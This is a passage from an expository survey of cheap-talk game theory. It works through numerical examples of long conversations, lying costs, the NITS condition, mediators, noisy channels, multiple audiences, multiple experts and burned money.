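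In the game where the receiver lost by asking, however, babbling survives the improved test too. If types a and b separate, type c wants to join them, and if a and b stay together, the receiver can still split them. Her loss therefore does not come from a flaw in the definition.

The sender could also compress the two days into one announcement. Baliga and Sjöström show that sequential neologism-proofness selects exactly the same equilibria as the announcement test with durability added. The choice between them depends on what one thinks the receiver can manage. Short messages over several days require her to foresee what each type will say next, while an announcement requires her only to follow a complicated speech. (They use the strong version of the announcement test. The ordinary version compares an announcement with rivals that may involve larger groups, so it doesn't fit a recursion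 that builds up from smaller ones.)

### Conversations with a planned end

A conversation over several rounds can convey more than a single report if the players can agree on when it stops. Robert Aumann and Sergiu Hart gave a general account of such conversations in games with finitely many types and actions in *Long Cheap Talk* (2003). Rounds in which the sender reveals information alternate with jointly controlled lotteries, in which both players name a random number at the same time and use the sum to decide what happens next. The sum wraps around at a fixed number, so it is random as long as one of the numbers is, and neither player can steer the result. The receiver's messages are therefore useful even though the receiver has no private information.

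Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *The art of conversation*, brought this kind of talk into the Crawford–Sobel model. With a bias of 0.1, one of their constructions works like this:

1. The sender says whether the type is below or above 0.2. If it is below, the receiver chooses 0.1 and the talk ends.
2. If it is above, each player names a whole number from 1 to 9. They add the two numbers and take the remainder after division by 9. Four of the nine possible remainders end the talk, and the receiver chooses 0.6.
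3. The other five let the sender speak again and say whether the type is below or above 0.4. The receiver then chooses 0.3 or 0.7.

A sender of type 0.4 would like the action 0.5, which is equally far from 0.3 and 0.7, so the last report is honest. A sender of type 0.2 would like 0.3. By reporting "below", this type gets 0.1 and loses 0.2² = 0.04. By reporting "above", it gets its ideal action with probability 5/9 and 0.6 with probability 4/9, for an expected loss of

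(5/9) × 0 + (4/9) × 0.3² = 0.04.

This type is indifferent, so lower types report "below" and higher types report "above".

At this bias, a single report can separate only two groups, while the conversation separates three groups in more than half of the cases where it needs to. The receiver's expected loss falls only slightly, from 0.0308 to 0.0300, but *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) reports an earlier proof that no cheap talk of any length can do better when the bias is at most 1/8.

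The lottery keeps low types honest because saying "above" carries the risk of ending up with the action 0.6. If the second report always followed, a sender of type 0.2 would be sure of getting its ideal action after saying "above", and types just below it would say "above" too. Without a lottery, three intervals require a bias below 1/12.

This conversation also depends on the receiver's ability to stop asking. When the lottery ends the talk, she knows only that the type is above 0.2, and her expected loss is about 0.053. An honest answer to "below or above 0.4?" would reduce her expected loss to about 0.023. The equilibrium holds because the players expect any further answer to be uninformative. If they expected her to ask anyway and get an honest answer, the lottery would not deter anyone.

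Krishna and Morgan give another construction for larger biases, including some above 1/4, where a single report conveys no information. A sender whose type is in a middle interval says so, and the talk ends. Senders at both extremes share a different message, after which a lottery determines whether the talk ends or the sender can say which extreme their type is at.

In one solution at a bias of 0.3, types from about 0.036 to 0.976 send one message, and the receiver chooses 0.506. The remaining types send the other message, after which the talk ends with probability 0.744 and the receiver chooses 0.400. Otherwise the sender reveals whether the type is low or high, and the receiver chooses 0.018 or 0.988. A sender of type 0.036 wants 0.336 and accepts the risk of a very low action because 0.400 is closer to that than 0.506 is. A sender of type 0.976 accepts a likely 0.400 for the chance of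 0.988. The receiver's expected loss is about 0.079, against 0.083 under babbling.

This kind of equilibrium exists for biases up to 1/√8, or about 0.354. *Straight Talk* shows that longer conversations do even better when the bias is between 1/8 and 1/√8. The equilibria it studies combine reports and lotteries so that, in each round, one of the sender's two messages ends the talk, and so does one of the lottery's two outcomes. Within this class, adding a round always improves the best equilibrium. Players whose interests are closer use more messages when there is a single report, but conversation can reverse this pattern because two rounds are enough at low biases.

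The result covers only evenly spread types and squared losses, and it doesn't cover every way of structuring a conversation. At a bias of 0.2, for example, the sender's first message can group the types into alternating intervals, and the receiver may or may not ask another question after either of the two possible messages.

### Advice on one problem after another

A receiver who consults the same sender on many separate problems can punish lies instead of planning when to stop asking. Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that renegotiation weakens these punishments so much that the receiver cannot get close to her best possible payoff. Their theorem assumes that the players' interests conflict to some degree and that the receiver's best action is different in every state.

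The simplest example shows how much the receiver can lose. Each period there is a new project, which is good with probability 1/3. The sender learns whether it is good, and the receiver approves or rejects it. The receiver gets 1 for approving a good project or rejecting a bad one, and 0 otherwise. The sender gets 1 whenever the receiver approves.

If the sender is honest and the receiver follows every report, the receiver gets 1 and the sender gets 1/3. The receiver can make honesty more attractive by approving some projects regardless of the report. This lowers her average payoff and raises the sender's by the same amount, so if her average is v, the sender's is 4/3 − v.

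After a lie, she follows the sender's reports with probability q and otherwise rejects the project. This gives her 2/3 + q/3 if the sender reports honestly during the punishment. She must get at least v, or she too would want to end it, so q must be at least 3v − 2. But the sender could call every project good during the punishment and get q. That has to be less than 4/3 − v, the payoff from staying honest in the first place. Hence

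3v − 2 < 4/3 − v, so v < 5/6.

Without advice, the receiver would reject everything and get 2/3. With renegotiation, she therefore loses at least half of what perfectly honest advice could add. To get close to 5/6, she has to approve about one project in four regardless of the report.

The loss is much smaller in the standard model. Suppose that the receiver answers a truthful report of θ with θ + c, so that she loses c² and the sender loses (b − c)². The punishment that Kivinen and Kuzmics use has a cut-off x. The receiver takes reports below x at face value and answers all higher ones with x. She loses (1 − x)³/3 if the sender is honest, while a sender who exaggerates freely still loses (1 − x + b)³/3. For the punishment to work, these losses must satisfy

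(1 − x)³/3 ≤ c² and (1 − x + b)³/3 > (b − c)².

At a bias of 0.1, c has to be slightly above 0.031, so a concession of 0.03 is slightly too small. With the smallest concession that works, the receiver loses about 0.001 per period, compared with 0.031 in the best equilibrium with a single report. So "nothing close to the best payoff" can still mean a very good one. Even as the bias grows without limit, her lowest possible loss under renegotiation approaches only about 0.017, far below the 0.083 she loses under babbling.

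These limits arise because punishing the sender also lowers the receiver's own payoff. In Kivinen and Kuzmics's example, the receiver has two actions for each state that are equally good for her, one of which can hurt the sender badly. She can punish a lie without hurting herself, so she has no reason to forgive it, and she can still get her best payoff when renegotiation is possible.

The players also need to find out about lies. The main analysis assumes that after each problem both players see the other's whole plan, including any randomisation. The theorem still holds if they see only the true state, the message and the action. But under this weaker assumption, Kivinen and Kuzmics can show only that the positive result holds approximately for the project game, where the receiver approves some projects at random, and only if reopening an agreement has a small cost. Even then, the receiver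 has to learn the truth about each problem after she has acted.

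## Small costs of lying and occasional honest senders

In the models so far, a lie is no worse for the sender than a true statement that gets the same response, except where long relationships allow punishment. But many people have a slight dislike of lying, and a few tell the truth without considering whether a lie would benefit them. An equilibrium that exists only when such influences are completely absent is a poor prediction, so another test is to add a small amount of them and see which equilibria remain.

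### The lowest type's incentive to separate

In the Crawford–Sobel model, the results of this test depend mainly on the lowest type. Chen and colleagues call their condition NITS, for "no incentive to separate". An equilibrium satisfies it if the lowest type does at least as well as it would if the receiver knew its type and responded optimally.

With a bias of 0.1, type 0 wants the action 0.1. A receiver who knew the type would choose 0, and the sender would lose 0.1² = 0.01. Under babbling the receiver chooses 0.5 and type 0 loses 0.4² = 0.16, so babbling fails because type 0 would do better if the receiver knew its type. In the two-interval equilibrium the receiver chooses 0.15 for type 0, which loses only 0.05² = 0.0025, so this equilibrium passes.

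The lowest type of sender, type 0, can prefer to be identified even though it wants to look higher. This happens when it shares a message with so many higher types that the receiver's action overshoots what type 0 wants. Type 0 wants the action b and gets x₁/2, where x₁ is the length of the first interval. If it were identified, the receiver would choose 0, which is b away from its ideal. The equilibrium therefore passes if x₁/2 is at most 2b, or x₁ ≤ 4b.

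An equilibrium fails NITS exactly when there is another with one more interval. The lengths of N intervals satisfy Nx₁ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1, and an equilibrium with N + 1 intervals exists if and only if 2bN(N + 1) < 1. Replacing the 1 in the inequality with the left side of the equation gives 4b < x₁, which is the condition for failing NITS.

Chen and colleagues prove part of this for the model's wider class of preferences. If an equilibrium with N actions fails NITS, one with N + 1 actions exists. Since the number of actions has an upper limit, every equilibrium with the most actions passes. NITS therefore never rejects every equilibrium, whereas Farrell's test does here.

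Under a monotonicity condition, only the equilibrium with the most actions passes. The condition is that lengthening the first interval, which starts at 0, raises every later boundary when the boundaries are computed one after another from the indifference equation. The standard version satisfies this because its nth boundary, nx₁ + 2bn(n − 1), increases with x₁, the length of the first interval. Several equilibria may pass when the condition fails or when there are finitely many types. For example, if the type is 0, 1/2 or 1 with equal probability and the bias is below 1/4, babbling fails, but full revelation and an equilibrium in which only type 0 identifies itself both pass.

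One argument for NITS concerns unexpected messages. In the two-interval equilibrium, the receiver can answer such a message with any action from 0 to 0.05 without giving any type a reason to send it. Under babbling, any answer other than 0.5 would attract some types, so the receiver has to answer every possible message with 0.5.

Any equilibrium that fails NITS also fails Farrell's test, because the lowest types can then credibly claim to be low. But NITS does not take into account credible claims to be high, such as the one that upsets the two-interval equilibrium. Chen and colleagues defend this asymmetry by supposing that a sender could prove that its type is no higher than it really is. Their example is a committee that deliberates in private and wants the public to think it took longer than it did. The time of its announcement proves that it had finished deliberating by then. Such proof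 leaves every equilibrium that satisfies NITS intact, as one would expect when senders want to look higher, but it upsets the others because type 0 would use it.

Chen and colleagues leave open how to choose the lowest type in games without a natural order. Games 1 and 2 have no such order, since neither type wants to pose as the other. Full revelation would pass their test whichever type one chose as the lowest, because it already gives each type what it would get if identified.

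### A few honest senders and credulous receivers

Chen and colleagues give two formal justifications for NITS. In both, a message is a number m between 0 and 1, which literally means "my type is m". In the first, there is a small probability that the sender is honest and states the true type. There is another small probability that the receiver is credulous and acts as if every message were true. Otherwise both players are strategic, and they know these probabilities.

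Suppose the bias is 0.1 and all strategic senders babble by claiming to be type 1. Only an honest sender then says "0.05", so even a strategic receiver believes it and chooses 0.05. A strategic sender of type 0 would therefore prefer to say "0.05", which loses 0.0025, than "1", which loses about 0.16. Low claims are believable if only honest senders make them, however rare those senders are, so babbling is not an equilibrium.

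The theorem covers equilibria in which higher strategic types never make lower claims. As the shares of honest senders and credulous receivers shrink to zero, any limit of such equilibria satisfies NITS. The restriction is necessary because, in a version with finitely many types, messages and actions, and squared losses, every equilibrium of the original game is the limit of some equilibria that violate the restriction. Roughly speaking, if strategic senders can also use the low messages, they can make the honest senders' effect on the receiver's beliefs negligible. The restriction alone would not guarantee NITS, since every equilibrium outcome of the original model can arise with higher types making higher claims.

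### A vanishing cost of lying

In the second justification, every sender is strategic but incurs a cost kC(m, θ) for claiming to be type m when the true type is θ. The cost rises as the claim moves away from the truth in either direction. Chen and colleagues again assume that higher types never make lower claims. They also assume that the receiver never answers a higher claim with a lower action, even if nobody makes that claim in equilibrium.

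Babbling at a bias of 0.1 then fails for any positive k. Suppose all types make the same claim and the receiver answers it with 0.5. If the claim is below 1, type 1 would rather say "1", because this is true and the receiver's answer will be at least as high. So all types must be saying "1". But then type 0 would rather say "0", because the receiver's answer will be between 0 and 0.5, which is at least as good for type 0 as 0.5, and type 0 avoids the cost of lying.

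Type 0 has less reason to break away from the two-interval equilibrium. If the receiver responds to the message "0" with the action 0, type 0 loses 0.0075 more than it would with the action 0.15, and avoiding a lie does not make up for this when k is small. Chen and colleagues prove that, as k goes to zero, any limit of these equilibria satisfies NITS, but they don't know whether this still holds without the restrictions.

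Dilmé (2023), in *Robust Information Transmission*, reaches a similar result by asking which outcomes remain equilibrium outcomes whatever form a small communication cost takes. Under standard conditions, these are the outcomes with the most actions, in which a single message leads to each action. Unlike the lying-cost argument, his does not restrict players to monotonic strategies, but it requires an outcome to survive many kinds of cost instead of one.

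A small lying cost does much less in Game 1, because declining to answer is not a lie. Babbling survives if both types refuse to answer. Full revelation also survives if the receiver assumes that a refusal comes from type s. Neither outcome requires a lie, so the cost does not select between them. Farrell's test does, because it assumes that the receiver takes the refusal literally.

### Exaggeration when lies cost more

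*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by Kartik, examines lying costs of any size, which may come from penalties for detected lies, the work of falsifying accounts, or a dislike of lying. Credulous receivers have the same effect as a lying cost, since a false claim changes what they do. In the equilibria he studies, nearly all senders exaggerate. Low types each make a different claim, so the receiver learns their types exactly, while high types share the highest claims.

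A worked example shows how exaggeration and learning fit together. Let the sender lose (a − θ − b)² + k(m − θ)², and suppose that the receiver can infer each low type from its claim. By making the claim of a type slightly higher by δ, a sender raises the action by δ and reduces the first loss by about 2bδ. If everyone exaggerates by the same amount e, the cost of lying rises by about 2keδ. The two effects balance when

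e = b/k.

The lowest type tells the truth, and exaggeration rises quickly with type. When the sender's bias is b = 0.1 and the cost of lying is k = 1, it levels off at about 0.1, so type 0.1 claims about 0.184 and type 0.5 claims about 0.6. The receiver corrects for the exaggeration and responds to the claim of 0.6 with the action 0.5.

Type 0.5 would avoid the cost of lying by saying "0.5", but the receiver would then take it for type 0.4, and the sender's loss would be 0.04 instead of 0.02. The sender therefore has to exaggerate just to avoid being underestimated. As Kartik notes, the sender is like the workers in Spence's model who pay for unproductive education.

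Since no sender can claim a type above 1, the highest types have limited room to exaggerate. In this example, all types above about 0.862 claim to be 1, and the receiver responds with 0.931. The receiver's expected loss is about 0.0002, compared with 0.031 in the best cheap-talk equilibrium. The sender's expected loss also falls, from 0.041 to about 0.019, including the cost of lying.

As the cost of lying rises, claims approach the truth and fewer types pool at the top of the scale. Kartik shows that some pooling remains however high the cost, because the scale has an upper end. He doesn't rule out other equilibria, but only these satisfy a refinement that Bernheim and Severinov proposed. In these equilibria, a receiver who knows how much senders exaggerate can learn a great deal from their messages, even though almost all of them are literally false.

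### Dominance and learning

Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, select the same equilibrium with costless messages. They assume that messages have a commonly known order, that higher types never send lower messages, and that the receiver never answers a higher message with a lower action. The sender's strategy must also fit every unused message into this order. For example, if all types send the middle one of three messages, the receiver attributes the lowest to type 0 and the highest to type 1.

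The next step is to repeatedly delete weakly dominated strategies, meaning strategies that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. Consider a bias of 0.1 and two messages, "low" and "high". The sender's strategy is a cut-off, with types above it sending "high" and types below it sending "low". Wherever the cut-off lies, the types that send "high" average at least 0.5 and those that send "low" average at most 0.5. This rules out some of the receiver's responses, which in turn rules out some cut-offs, and so on.

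| Round | Answer to "low" | Answer to "high" | Sender's cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.15 to 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.075 to 0.325 | 0.575 to 0.825 | 0.225 to 0.475 |
| 3 | 0.113 to 0.238 | 0.613 to 0.738 | 0.263 to 0.388 |
| Limit | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.3 |

Each round halves the remaining range of cut-offs, and only the two-interval equilibrium is left.

The same bounds help describe learning in which each player repeatedly chooses a best response to what the other did last. From any starting point, play stays between the path that starts with the lowest strategies and the one that starts with the highest. If only one equilibrium outcome satisfies NITS and there are enough messages to support it, both paths lead to it, so play leads to it from any starting point.

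Gordon and colleagues show that when there are more messages than needed, senders end up using only the highest ones, and the receiver answers the unused ones with the action for type 0. This can last only if type 0 doesn't prefer that action to the one it already gets, which is what NITS requires. Senders also ended up abandoning the lowest message in the earlier adjustment process.

In this theory, the effect of adding a message depends on how many are already available. With a bias of 0.05, two messages lead to two intervals. A third makes the three-interval equilibrium possible, while a fourth changes the words senders use but not what the receiver learns.

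Without the assumption about order, a player might have good reason to use a strategy that the theory excludes, and weak dominance would no longer select an equilibrium even in a simple game of common interest. The general theorems also require assessing the receiver's response to each message separately, including messages sent with probability zero. Gordon and colleagues conjecture, but could not prove, that ordinary weak dominance gives the same result whatever the order of deletion. If several equilibria satisfy NITS, the outcome of learning depends on its starting point.

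### Senders whose preferences hardly depend on their type

These results rely on higher types wanting higher actions. When the sender's payoffs do not depend on its type, talk can be informative only if the sender is indifferent between the messages it sends, and a small change might destroy that indifference. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) works out what such a sender can achieve.

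The main example is a think tank that advises a lawmaker. One of two reforms is good and the other is bad. Each is equally likely to be the good one, and only the think tank knows which it is. The think tank gets 0 from the status quo, 1 from reform 1 and 2 from reform 2, regardless of which reform is good. If the lawmaker gets 3 from the status quo, 4 from a good reform and 0 from a bad one, the lawmaker will adopt a reform only if it is good with probability at least 3/4, and so will keep the status quo without advice.

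If the lawmaker believed every recommendation, the think tank would always recommend reform 2. To make its advice credible, the think tank has to make that recommendation less valuable. It does this by recommending reform 2 whenever reform 2 is good, and also a third of the time when reform 1 is good. A recommended reform 2 is then good with probability 3/4, so the lawmaker is indifferent between it and the status quo and chooses each with probability 1/2. This gives the think tank an average payoff of 1. A recommendation of reform 1 is always correct, so the lawmaker follows it, and the think tank again gets 1. The think tank therefore has no reason to prefer either message, and both players do better than under babbling.

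Lipnowski and Ravid prove that a sender can get a given payoff above its babbling payoff in equilibrium if and only if some way of informing the receiver would give the sender at least that payoff after every message. That way of informing the receiver need not itself be an equilibrium. Telling the lawmaker the whole truth would give the think tank either 1 or 2, so it can get 1 in equilibrium. It can't get more, because no way of informing the lawmaker makes reform 2 look more promising after every message. If the think tank could commit to its mix of messages, the lawmaker could follow every recommendation, and the think tank would get 5/3 on average.

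One can find the sender's best equilibrium payoff by graphing the sender's highest payoff against the receiver's belief, then filling each valley to the height of its lower side. Lipnowski and Ravid call the resulting curve the quasiconcave envelope.

In *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives*, Steg, Garashli and colleagues (2023) ask which of these equilibria remain if the type matters slightly to the sender. Suppose reform 2 is worth 2 + d₁ to the think tank when reform 1 is good and 2 + d₂ when reform 2 is good, where d₁ and d₂ are tiny. Let q be the probability that the lawmaker follows a recommendation of reform 2. When reform 1 is good, the think tank has to be indifferent between the messages, so q(2 + d₁) = 1. When reform 2 is good, the think tank only has to be willing to recommend reform 2, so q(2 + d₂) ≥ 1.

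The lawmaker can satisfy both conditions by adjusting q slightly, as long as d₂ is at least d₁. The equilibrium therefore survives if the think tank likes reform 2 a little more when the reform is good, but disappears if the think tank likes it a little more when the reform is bad.

Steg and colleagues call an equilibrium robust if there are whole regions of payoffs, arbitrarily close to the original ones, where the game has an equilibrium close to it. If an equilibrium had to survive every small change in payoffs, no equilibrium payoffs would remain beyond those available under babbling. In the original think-tank game, the think tank can get any payoff from 0 to 1 in equilibrium, but only 0 and 1 are robust. The payoffs in between require the think tank to be indifferent whichever reform is good, and no single q can make it indifferent in both cases when d₁ and d₂ differ.

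Their general theorem says that with two types, some robust equilibrium always gives the sender its best equilibrium payoff. An equilibrium with two messages that gives the sender more than babbling is robust in exactly three cases:

- The messages fully reveal the type.
- One message reveals a type for certain, and the receiver has at least three best actions, counting those after either message.
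- The receiver has at least four such actions.

More actions help because the receiver can mix them in more ways to keep the sender indifferent. Steg and colleagues could not extend the theorem to three or more types, but found no counterexample.

The results above assume that the receiver knows the sender's preferences. *The (non-)robustness of influential cheap talk* (2014) shows that if the receiver is slightly unsure of them, and they still do not depend on the sender's type, only babbling survives. This answers the question Wolitzky left open about the seller with two goods. The buyer would learn from her recommendation about her own taste, not about the goods.

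The result changes if the type matters enough to outweigh such private tastes. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (2024) finds that even preferences that depend only slightly on the type can then support robust communication. A small lying cost can also help by giving the sender a reason to prefer the true message. It makes some informative equilibria robust to the receiver's uncertainty but eliminates others.

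## Mediators, noise, extra listeners, second senders and evidence

So far the sender has spoken directly and privately to a receiver who has no other source and cannot check what she hears. Each of the remaining kinds of channel changes one of these conditions, and some give the sender an incentive to tell the truth where there was none before.

### A line that sometimes fails

A message can become more credible if it might get lost. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, trace this idea to an example of Roger Myerson's, in which the sender can communicate only by a carrier pigeon that arrives half the time. The following payoffs fit the example. The two types are equally likely, and the sender's payoff comes first.

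| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 2, 3 | 0, 2 | −1, 0 |
| Type B | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

If messages always arrive, talk is useless. If the receiver learned the sender's type, she would choose X for type A and Z for type B. Type B would then get 0 by telling the truth and 1 by claiming to be A, so it would lie. The receiver therefore chooses Y whatever she hears and gets 2.

Type A can send the pigeon while type B stays silent. If it arrives, the receiver knows she faces type A and chooses X. If it doesn't, the probability of type A is 1/3, and Y is a best reply. Type A now gets 1 on average instead of 0. Type B gets 2 by staying silent and would get 1.5 by sending the pigeon. The receiver's average payoff rises from 2 to 2.25.

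Type B is willing to be honest because, when no pigeon arrives, the sender could still be a type A whose pigeon was lost. This possibility must be likely enough. If the sender has two pigeons and type A sends both, the probability of type A when neither arrives is only 1/5. The receiver then does better with Z, so type B starts sending pigeons too.

Adding a telephone would also end the honest use of the pigeon. The message "my type is A" is a credible neologism on the telephone by Farrell's test, because it would raise type A's payoff from 1 to 2 and lower type B's from 2 to 1. But once type A always telephones, not telephoning would reveal type B, so type B telephones too. The receiver then chooses Y again, and type A gets 0. Adding a better channel can therefore leave some worse off and no one better off.

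### What a mediator can add

A mediator can garble messages deliberately. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, study a mediator who hears the sender's report in private and recommends an action, which the receiver is free to ignore. The revelation principle allows them to consider only mediators to whom the sender reports the exact type honestly and whose advice the receiver follows. The mediator has to randomise to be useful, because the sender could pass on or withhold parts of the information without a mediator.

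At a bias of 0.1 in the Crawford–Sobel model, one of the best rules is as follows:

- With probability 1/126, recommend 0.1 whatever the sender reports.
- Otherwise, recommend 0.1 if the reported type is below 0.04, 0.18 if it is between 0.04 and 0.32, and 0.66 if it is higher.

When the receiver hears "0.1", the odds are five to one that the type really is below 0.04. The types below 0.04 average 0.02 and the types behind a random recommendation average 0.5, so her best action is

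(5/6) × 0.02 + (1/6) × 0.5 = 0.1,

which is what the mediator recommends. A sender of type 0.04 wants 0.14, halfway between 0.1 and 0.18, and a sender of type 0.32 wants 0.42, halfway between 0.18 and 0.66. No type gains from a false report.

Without the random recommendations, the receiver would answer the lowest group with 0.02, and type 0.04 would much rather have 0.18. The noise raises the lowest action to a level that low types are willing to accept. The receiver can then distinguish three groups instead of the two possible with a single direct report. Blume and colleagues obtain the same outcome from a line that replaces one message in 126 with a random one. They calculate that the finer division into groups alone would reduce the receiver's expected loss by 0.0028. The garbled messages add 0.0004 to that loss, and her inability to tell which messages are garbled adds another 0.0015.

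How much any mediator can achieve depends only on type 0, which follows from two facts. Let R be the receiver's expected loss, L₀ the expected loss of type 0, and y the recommended action.

1. The receiver follows a recommendation only if it equals the average type given that recommendation. Hence E[y] = 1/2 and E[yθ] = E[y²] = 1/3 − R. The sender's expected loss is R + b².
2. If no type wants to misreport, a type's expected loss falls at the rate 2(ȳ(θ) − θ − b) as θ rises, where ȳ(θ) is the average action for type θ. Adding up these changes from type 0 gives another expression for the sender's expected loss, L₀ − 2E[(y − θ − b)(1 − θ)], which equals L₀ − 2R + b.

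Setting the two expressions equal gives

R = [L₀ + b(1 − b)] / 3.

The receiver therefore does best when type 0 gets exactly the action it wants. The same formula applies to direct talk, since a mediator could imitate it.

| Outcome at b = 0.1 | Action for type 0 | L₀ | Receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.0833 |
| Two intervals | 0.15 | 0.0025 | 0.0308 |
| Best mediator | 0.1 | 0 | 0.0300 |

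The mediator improves on the two-interval equilibrium by less than 3 per cent. Krishna and Morgan's conversation with a lottery does equally well, because it also gives type 0 the action 0.1. Goltsman and colleagues prove that a conversation of limited length can match the best mediator at every bias up to 1/8, but not between 1/8 and 1/2. At a bias of 0.3, the receiver loses 0.07 with the best mediator, compared with about 0.079 in the conversation described earlier. A mediator can still help a little at a bias of 0.4, where the only known equilibrium of direct talk is babbling. At biases of 1/2 or more, no mediator can make talk informative.

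Binding the receiver would help her far more than noise does. If an arbitrator could enforce the decision, the best rule at a bias of 0.1 would let the sender choose any action up to 0.9. Types below 0.8 would get their preferred action, and the receiver's expected loss would be about 0.009. In most cases she would accept an action 0.1 too high in return for accurate information. Without enforcement, she would learn the type and then correct for the bias, so the sender would stop being honest.

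When both sides in a dispute have private information, a mediator can also help by keeping it confidential. Horner, Morelli and Squintani show that a mediator with no enforcement power can do as well as an arbitrator by not letting a strong party learn that its opponent is weak. Direct talk cannot do this because each party hears everything the other says.

### A second listener

In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) use a model with two states of the world and two listeners. Each listener chooses between an action suited to state 1 and an action suited to state 2. In state i, the sender gets vᵢ if listener one takes the action suited to that state and wᵢ if listener two does. The sender gets 0 from a listener who takes the other action.

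If v₂ is negative, for example, the sender in state 2 wants listener one to believe the state is 1. The sender can therefore be honest with listener one in private only if neither v₁ nor v₂ is negative, and the same condition on w₁ and w₂ applies to listener two. Whether the sender can be honest in public depends only on the sums v₁ + w₁ and v₂ + w₂.

| Case | v₁, v₂ | w₁, w₂ | Honest with one alone | Honest with two alone | Honest in public |
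|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| One-sided discipline | 3, 3 | −1, 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Mutual discipline | 3, −1 | −1, 3 | no | no | yes |
| Subversion | 1, 1 | −3, 1 | yes | no | no |
| No communication | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | no | no | no |

Under mutual discipline, a sender speaking to each listener in private would always tell listener one that it is state 1 and listener two that it is state 2. In public the sender cannot do both, and telling the truth earns 2 in either state, compared with 0 for lying. A firm is in this position if it wants its bondholders to think it is rich and its union to think it is poor. Under subversion, the sender would be honest when speaking to listener one in private. In public, however, honesty in state 1 gains the sender only 1 from listener one and loses 3 through listener two's reaction. Farrell and Gibbons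 suggest letters of recommendation as an example, since a referee may be less honest if the candidate will read the letter.

In this model, a sender who would be honest with each listener alone would also be honest with both together, because a sum of non-negative numbers is non-negative. This result depends on there being only two states. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, finds that with three types, a sender may be able to inform the listeners privately even when no public statement is credible.

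Even when public honesty is an equilibrium, the sender may prefer to say nothing. Suppose a manager knows which of two employees will be promoted and wants both to stay. An employee who is sure of being passed over leaves, but one who is unsure stays. The mutual discipline payoffs fit this example if state i means that employee i will be promoted. If the manager honestly announces the promotion to both, the manager gets 3 from the promoted employee, who stays, and −1 from the other, who leaves, for a total of 2. If the manager reveals nothing, both stay and the manager gets 3.

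This recreates Game 1. The manager prefers saying "I won't tell you" in both states, so the employees learn nothing from it and both stay. That makes it a credible neologism against the honest announcement. Farrell and Gibbons find the opposite when both listeners would take actions suited to the same state if they acted on the prior alone. An honest announcement then passes Farrell's test whenever it is an equilibrium, and silence fails except in borderline cases. So whether adding a listener produces honest talk depends on what both listeners would do if they heard nothing, as well as on the sums in the table.

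If the sender can choose between speaking in public and in private, the choice itself may reveal information. Farrell and Gibbons leave this open because their model has only two states, so a choice that revealed the state would leave no information for the message to add.

### A second sender

In *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, Ambrus and Lu (2013) credit Krishna and Morgan with first observing that a receiver who consults two experts can learn the exact truth, even on a scale where a single expert could only give a vague answer.

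In the simplest case, two senders both know the type, have a bias of 0.1, and report at the same time. The receiver believes the lower report. If one sender is honest, the other gains nothing by exaggerating, because the receiver ignores the higher report. Understating would lower an action that is already lower than the sender would like. Both senders can therefore report the exact truth.

They would do better by colluding. If both add 0.1 to the truth, the receiver chooses the action that both want, and neither has any reason to back out. Speaking in turn has the same effect without any agreement, because the first sender can exaggerate and count on the second to confirm it. Krishna and Morgan's *A model of expertise* (2001) shows that when experts speak in turn, one round of reports never reveals everything. Consulting two experts with biases in the same direction is no better than consulting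 one. If their biases are opposed, a second expert always helps, and a longer debate with rebuttals can sometimes reveal everything.

Opposed experts who report at the same time are less likely to collude, but the receiver needs a way to respond when their reports conflict. Suppose that one sender wants the action to be 0.1 above the type and the other wants it 0.1 below. The first reports 0.55 and the second reports 0.5. If the receiver averages the reports, each sender gains by misreporting in the direction it prefers. The receiver can deter both by choosing an action that neither wants, such as 0.8. If the type is 0.5, the first sender lied and would have preferred 0.5 to 0.8. If the type is 0.55, the second lied and would have preferred 0.55 to 0.8.

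But the receiver would choose 0.8 only if she expected the type to be about 0.8, and neither expert has reported anything close to that. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium permits this belief because honest experts who know the type never disagree, so Bayes's rule doesn't apply when they do. If experts occasionally make mistakes, the rule does apply, and a receiver who hears 0.55 and 0.5 will usually conclude that one of the reports is right and no longer want to carry out the threat. The rule of believing the lower report has a similar weakness, because the lower report is as likely to be the mistaken one as the higher. According to Ambrus and Lu, Marco Battaglini showed in 2002 that no equilibrium on a single scale is fully revealing when opposed experts sometimes observe a random number instead of the type.

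Ambrus and Lu show that the receiver can still come close to learning the truth if the scale is long compared with the biases. They ask each sender for a different part of the answer, so the reports cannot conflict. A variant of their scheme works when both biases are 0.01 in size. The scale is split into 90 equal cells, numbered from 0 to 89. One sender reports the remainder when the cell's number is divided by 9, and the other does the same for 10. Every pair of remainders fits exactly one cell. For example, reports of 4 and 7 identify cell 67.

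Neither report is much use alone, but together they locate the type to within about 0.01. If the first sender lies and the second is honest, the receiver lands at least ten cells from the truth, a distance of 0.11 or more. If only the second lies, the receiver lands at least nine cells away. Each sender wants to move the action by only 0.01, so neither lies. A rare mistake sends the receiver to the wrong cell, but it leaves no unexplained mismatch and hardly affects the incentives.

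At a bias of 0.1, the scheme fails because the scale is too short. If the cells were small enough to be informative, some false answers would be close to what the sender wants. The scheme also fails if each expert always sees a slightly different number, since an expert near the edge of a cell cannot tell which cell the other's number falls in. For some errors of this kind, Ambrus and Lu add an earlier round in which one expert announces cell boundaries chosen so that a single cell covers every number the other might have seen. They also construct an equilibrium with a mediator, who can punish reports that could not both be honest. None of these arrangements protects the receiver if the two experts agree on a false story beforehand.

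### Paying to be believed

A sender can also back up a message by wasting, or "burning", money where the receiver can see it. David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks added this option to the Crawford–Sobel model in 2000, and *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) corrects and extends their results. Burning a given sum costs every type the same, whereas a lying cost depends on how far the claim is from the truth. Burning money can still separate types, because higher types gain more from a higher action and so are willing to burn more to get it.

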